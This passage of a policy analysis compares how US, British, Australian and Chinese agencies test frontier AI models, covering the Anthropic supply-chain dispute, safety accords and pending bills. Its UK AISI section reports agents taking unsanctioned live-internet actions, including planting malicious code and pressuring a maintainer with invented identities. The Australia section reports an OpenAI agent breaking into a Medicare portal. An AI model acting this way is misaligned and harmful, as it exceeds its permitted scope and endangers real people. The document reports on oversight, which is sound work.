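The War Department was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude. The company had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission for "all lawful use", and the talks broke down.

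On February 27, 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that they would drop Anthropic as a government supplier. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, a 2011 law on defense purchasing and a broader 2018 law. It ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. Congress passed these laws mainly to prevent foreign sabotage, but Anthropic is an American company that had stated its restrictions openly.

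Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the 2011-law designation in March, along with Trump's order to the whole government. On August 27 she set the designation aside, because that law requires a risk from an "adversary". She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly.
- In Washington, the federal appeals court declined in April to suspend the 2018-law designation, and on September 25 it upheld it by two votes to one.

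The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives didn't matter. He wrote that the department reasonably worried that a defense system might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to mean something hostile or deceptive, like the words around it, and warned that any contractor with restrictions the government disliked could now be labeled a supply chain risk.

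Her reading seems closer to what Congress was worried about, but the majority's concern is reasonable, because a commander needs to know whether a system will work when he uses it. The department could have met that concern by buying from another company, without applying a label that drives other customers away. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* describes how the appeals court had acknowledged evidence of departing business customers and billions of dollars in projected losses. The majority replied in September that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have been just as stigmatizing.

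Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request in October, and the government opposed it on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The designation stands unless that court or a higher one rules otherwise. It applies to the War Department and its contractors but doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

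The designation could not have stopped Anthropic from selling Claude to the public, but it may still affect public safeguards indirectly. The ruling gives a developer that wants military contracts a reason not to build firm refusals into a model it also sells to the public, unless it maintains a separate government version, as Anthropic did.

### Tester, customer and opponent

NSA is part of the War Department, yet it kept using Mythos during the dispute. Defense One reports that the agency has "gotten carveouts", but the terms are not public. The exemption makes sense for NSA, since foreign hackers won't avoid a good tool because of the Pentagon's dispute with its maker. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic's products endanger the department's systems. In court, Anthropic pointed to the government's continued use of its government model, but the judges found this unpersuasive,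 according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Within eight months, one company dealt with the US government in all of these ways:

| 2026 | Part of the government | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| February and March | War Department | Designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| April | NSA, in the same department | Was using Mythos Preview |
| Weeks before the June launch | US government testers | Tried to break Fable 5's safeguards |
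| June 12 | Commerce Department | Restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce Department | Lifted the restrictions after the company made commitments |
| September 25 | War Department | Won in the appeals court |
| September 29 | White House | Signed a safety accord with Anthropic and five other companies |

Departments in a large government often disagree, but security testing becomes harder when a developer can't be sure what officials will do with what they learn. The appeals court cited occasions when Claude had refused tasks from government users, treating the government's experience as a customer as evidence against its supplier. A developer's lawyers might reasonably ask whether NSA's test results could be used in a similar case, and advise the company to give the testers as little as possible.

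The memorandum of June 5 adds to that worry by directing the military and intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which the national security agencies rely, according to Mondaq. This protects a military unit from losing its software during an operation. However, a developer that discovers a dangerous fault may need to change or withdraw the model quickly, and the contract would have to allow that.

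The clause would be of little use against Alder. The policies concern how the government acquires and uses AI, so releasing a dangerous product to the public wouldn't clearly violate them. An agency could end its contracts with Alder for other reasons, but a company with many private customers might accept the loss.

### Who decides in Washington

The civilian center's experience shows how much politics can affect technical work. In April the center chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director. Transformer reported that the White House removed him after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall was leading the center when the export dispute began, but by November the center again had no permanent head.

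Fall reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's new model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before the shutdown. Transformer found that these tests had little influence on what followed. It describes a contest among people with access to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. But when a congresswoman asked who had assessed the risk, Kessler pointed to the civilian center. Both accounts could be true if officials received the center's findings and then decided on other grounds.

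Moving the decision to NSA might protect it from some political pressure, because removing a general attracts more attention than removing the head of a small civilian office. But the president can also dismiss the director of NSA, and Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh in April 2025 after the activist Laura Loomer urged him to. A secret threshold makes political pressure harder to notice, since outsiders can't see whether two companies with similar models received the same treatment.

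In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy as head of the new Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Michael had celebrated the September ruling by writing that "the hammer of justice has smashed" Anthropic's arguments.

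Trump announced that the task force would aim to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Clayton similarly told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*). But the charter also calls for the task force to review the risks of AI and how the government learns about breaches and hacks.

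Leading in AI can be compatible with staying safe. A country that is well ahead can delay a model for a month and keep its lead, and stolen weights would hurt both aims. The aims conflict when the country's best model turns out to be dangerous and a rival is close behind, as in Heron's case. The official weighing them in that case would also be responsible for preserving the lead.

The charter calls for ways to improve the federal response "under existing authorities", so the task force might not ask Congress for new ones. Its report is due within 120 days, which means around February 1, 2027, if that period began with the announcement. No findings appear to be public yet.

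### Staff, pay and money

A testing agency needs people who could earn far more at the companies they test. The general federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and frontier developers often pay experienced researchers several times that. NSA has the same problem, but it can offer hackers lawful permission to break into foreign networks, which no company can.

The budgets are also very uneven:

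| Body or proposal | Annual money |
|---|---|
| The civilian center, 2026 | About $15 million, a third of it borrowed from a government technology fund |
| Ceiling in the House for the center | $20 million |
| A draft bill's figure for the center | $100 million |
| UK AISI | Just under $90 million, at almost six times the center's funding |
| Commerce's export enforcement | $122 million now, $301 million requested |
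| NSA | Classified, but more than $10 billion in a leaked request for 2013 |

The increase Commerce wants for export enforcement alone is about 12 times the civilian center's budget. NSA's total is less informative because the public doesn't know how much of it goes to testing AI models. The center's small staff is highly regarded and includes Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. But according to Transformer, the published safety reports for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's June models credit UK AISI with finding several weaknesses and mention none found by the American center. The center may have reported its findings privately.

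Both kinds of agency therefore borrow expertise from the industry. Anthropic reportedly placed engineers at NSA to adapt Mythos, and the June memorandum proposes a reserve of private AI specialists whom the government could call on. These people know the models well, but they may expect to return to the companies whose work they have judged. The memorandum doesn't explain how the reserve would handle this conflict of interest.

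### Auditors and board committees

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and six companies signed on September 29, relies on the companies to check themselves. Mondaq describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unexpected behavior, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee makes sure problems get fixed.

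On December 3 the companies and the administration agreed on dates, which CNA reported:

- By December 31, 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires its auditor and announces a process for its controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it has minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have held the first meeting of its board committee.

So the auditor can arrive a month before the standards exist. That may not matter much in the first year, when an auditor will mostly be learning how the company works.

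Public companies have long had their accounts audited under a similar arrangement, but that one is enforced by law. A regulator inspects the accounting firms, and executives who mislead an auditor can go to prison. The AI accord has no penalties and no supervising agency. It also leaves open who qualifies as independent and whether anyone outside the company will see the reports.

If Alder had signed it, the auditor might tell the board about Heron's effect on hospitals, and the directors might well delay the launch, since anyone who has read a written warning has reason to fear lawsuits if patients are hurt. But the board could still legally release Heron on April 15. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

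### Bills that would create binding powers

Anthropic and OpenAI want a more predictable system than private letters and have pressed the administration to set out a regular process for reviewing new models, Axios reported. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set in law by Congress. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, also objected to making major policy through letters to individual companies. Kessler told a Republican who asked about his bureau's policies that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

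The bills that have made some progress in Congress are modest. A House committee worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act in June. The act would write the civilian center's existing duties into law, raise its funding to the $20 million ceiling and commission a study of whether it needs more authority or should be housed elsewhere. These changes would make the center harder to abolish, but developers could still ignore it.

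The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give the center $100 million and have it license private auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire one but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft would also override some state AI laws, and most Democrats found that part too broad. By July its sponsors were trying to pass it in pieces.

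A stronger bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create a mandatory testing program in the Energy Department, which already guards nuclear secrets. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. A developer that released an advanced model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill requires developers to cooperate with the tests but does not require their models to pass, so Alder could still release Heron after a bad result.

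To stop Heron, Congress would have to let an agency delay a release based on test results. The June dispute suggests limiting that power by requiring the agency to give the developer written reasons, end the delay after a fixed time unless a judge extends it, and let defenders keep using the model during the delay. Anthropic had none of these protections in June, and the last one would have helped NSA's red teams.

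## How Britain, Australia and China divide the work

Britain divides the work differently from the United States. A civilian institute tests AI models and publishes many of its results, and the signals intelligence agency contributes people and advice. Australia is building something similar after an AI agent broke into one of its government websites. In China, the civilian regulator can keep a chatbot off the market, but it also censors the internet.

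### Britain's civilian testers

GCHQ does roughly the same two jobs as NSA, intercepting foreign communications and protecting British secrets and networks. In 2016 the government set up the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as the public-facing part of GCHQ's defensive work. The NCSC publishes guidance, warns organizations about weaknesses in their networks and helps after serious attacks.

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is separate from both and belongs to the science ministry. It tests leading models before and after release and works with developers to strengthen their safeguards, according to a UK government factsheet. It has no regulatory powers, so a British version of Alder could also release Heron after a bad test result.

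Classified expertise seems to reach AISI mainly through people. Adam Beaumont, its interim director since September 2025, used to be GCHQ's chief AI officer, and its advisory board includes national security specialists. Beaumont presumably knows which attacks worry the intelligence agencies, and he could steer the institute toward testing for them without publishing the reason. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, because the institute's published work doesn't separate GCHQ's contribution from its own.

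Much of the institute's expertise comes from elsewhere. Its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer found that the institute had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding.

The two institutes differ more clearly in money, staff and freedom to publish than in their access to models. Both have worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses, and AISI said the companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. CAISI also has testing agreements with the main American developers.

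Like NSA, GCHQ faces a conflict between reporting software flaws and exploiting them. Under the process it described publicly in 2018, the hardest cases go to a committee chaired by the head of the NCSC, who is responsible for defence but still works within GCHQ.

### A simulated break-in

In April 2026 AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One of its tests used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model must complete 32 steps, from first scouting the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimated that human experts would need about 20 hours to do this, The Decoder reported.

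Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later, a newer version finished in six of ten. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that the newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that the newer version may not have been better at the first network. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of progress because no model had completed that network before.

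Testers also can't learn from an imitation network how a model would do against a company whose staff notice the intruder and cut it off, unless they add such defenders. But ordinary companies learned from the result that a model could now complete a long attack. Publishing the result gave attackers little help, as with the Kimi K3 assessment.

### When the testers lost control

The institute found its second important result by accident. In July 2026 it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing practice network with a new one. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it turned off the filters against hacking that the public versions normally have.

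Between July 25 and 28, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* gives enough detail to work out how they were distributed:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

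In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

About a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs went wrong, but that is a poor estimate of how often future runs would, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. Some later agents also found and used material that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs weren't independent.

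The institute's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going outside the intended limits as the only way to solve the task. The institute had no system for monitoring the runs live, and it hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet. OpenAI notes in its own account that the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the misbehavior.

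Security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour. The institute reported the incident to the NCSC and suspended further testing of Mythos, according to Eastern Eye. It also warned GitHub, which hosts the software project, and planned an outside review by METR.

The institute's links to GCHQ evidently didn't prevent a basic security mistake, though testing on a classified network would have. But the institute published the number of runs, the models involved and its own errors, so other testers can check whether they have made the same ones. If NSA had a similar accident during a classified test, it would have to decide how much of the record it could release, and might release nothing.

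### The Medicare portal in Australia

The Australian government has been the victim of a breach by an AI agent. At about 4 or 5 a.m. Australian time on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files. These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

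OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also described the agent's contact with three other government websites, including the health institute's, as "entirely normal". That description sounds generous given the later account of the agent's failed attempt to get unpublished data.

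The news took almost three months to reach Australia's cyber defenders:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | June 19 | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented it | By August 12 | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | September 10 | At least 29 |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber center | September 15 | 5 |

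OpenAI sent the email at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff noticed it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after it arrived.

Australia's national cyber center belongs to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's counterpart to NSA and GCHQ. On July 24, ASD published a warning about OpenAI's agents because of the Hugging Face intrusion (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It didn't know then that another OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government portal five weeks earlier. Once it learned of the breach, ASD helped with the forensic investigation and took part in the government's review.

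If OpenAI had written directly to ASD, the 88-day delay would have been at most five days shorter. OpenAI caused the rest by failing to notice the breach and then waiting to report it. The government could have avoided that wait only by detecting the agent itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government hadn't done so, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

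ASD might have been more useful before the breach, because the portal was outdated. The agency publishes a list of basic defenses called the Essential Eight. In May the government had told its departments to apply such basics and said they didn't need the most advanced AI to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Services Australia had also accepted ten recommendations from an earlier audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). It is unclear whether following all this advice would have stopped the agent. After the breach, the government ordered an urgent review of old systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

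### What Australia plans to change

In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged they currently decide for themselves whether to tell anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The federal police later said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

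On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. One is to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a set time. Another, described in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to explore a criminal offense for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The government hasn't yet settled the details of either.

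A third recommendation is to protect companies that report incidents, with rules similar to Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules. Those restrict what ASD may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyberattack, so that regulators can't easily use it against the company. The published rules for NSA's hacking tests give American developers no comparable assurance.

The Australian government also plans a regulator that could impose large penalties. The AI Safety Institute in the industry department would run independent tests of models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. ASD would presumably stick to defending networks and investigating incidents. The Australian institute can also learn from its British counterpart, since the two agreed in May to share findings and develop testing methods together, according to the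 UK government.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do the testing. Parliament won't receive the bill until 2027, so nobody can yet judge the arrangement by its results. The government has published the review's recommendations but withheld the findings behind them, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

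### China's regulator and its intelligence service

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is both a civilian regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission on internet policy. Unlike NSA and UK AISI, it can make companies meet security requirements before they offer a chatbot to the public. Under interim rules that the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023, a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had registered 346 generative AI services. Alder couldn't lawfully offer Heron to the Chinese public without going through this process.

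China publishes some of its pass marks. In February 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee told companies to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. A model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. Chinese developers can therefore read these thresholds in advance, whereas the threshold for a covered frontier model in the United States is secret.

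The Chinese pass marks, however, cover 31 risks that include political content the party forbids, discrimination, and violations of privacy or copyright. The document mentions malware and biological weapons as longer-term dangers but sets no pass mark for them. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that CAC officials were themselves questioning companies' models, often on politically sensitive subjects. A civilian agency in charge of testing may still put the government's political interests first.

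China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) spies abroad and looks for foreign spies at home. It belongs to a group, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), that reviews technology purchases and data handling for national security risks, but it isn't one of the seven agencies that issued the 2023 chatbot rules. In July 2021, MSS officers joined a CAC review inside the offices of Didi, a ride-hailing company, and they could presumably enter an AI company the same way. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organizations to support intelligence work.

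The reporting of software flaws provides better evidence of how the MSS uses civilian rules. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso concluded from Chinese public documents that some of these reports also reach the MSS, which could use the flaws for hacking before anyone repairs them. The NSA is also tempted to use flaws this way, but American law doesn't make companies report every flaw they find.

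The published rules leave the ministry's part in AI testing unclear. The ministry runs a center that evaluates the security of computer products, where it could test models for hacking skills. The 2023 rules and the standards committee's document don't mention such tests, or any secret indicators that the MSS might supply to the CAC. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has studied how China makes its AI rules, identifies the CAC as the leading agency. But his work is about who writes the rules, and an intelligence service could have a large role without writing any of them.

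### Whether a civilian front keeps the expertise

The British case shows that a civilian institute with intelligence links can test frontier models well and publish what it finds. It is weaker evidence that the links make the tests good. Neither of the two results required secret information to produce or understand, and many of the people who could have designed the tests came from AI companies and universities. If GCHQ's knowledge matters most for tests the institute doesn't publish, outsiders can't see the benefit.

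The United States already had much of this arrangement before June 2026, through CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce, which included NSA. CAISI then published fewer assessments because officials told it to stop, although the intelligence agencies' need for secrecy didn't require a complete halt. Copying Britain would therefore require more money for CAISI and some protection for its right to publish, not just a director hired from NSA. British ministers could presumably restrict UK AISI's reports too, but they have let it publish even an embarrassing one.

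Britain also depends on decisions made in Washington. UK AISI tests American models with their developers' consent, but the export controls in June cut off its access to models it was evaluating. An American institute wouldn't lose access to American models this way.

In Britain, Alder's engineer might still have to wait for a finding that depended on a GCHQ secret. But UK AISI's staff work regularly with developers and know what a repair requires, so they could help write a version she can use.
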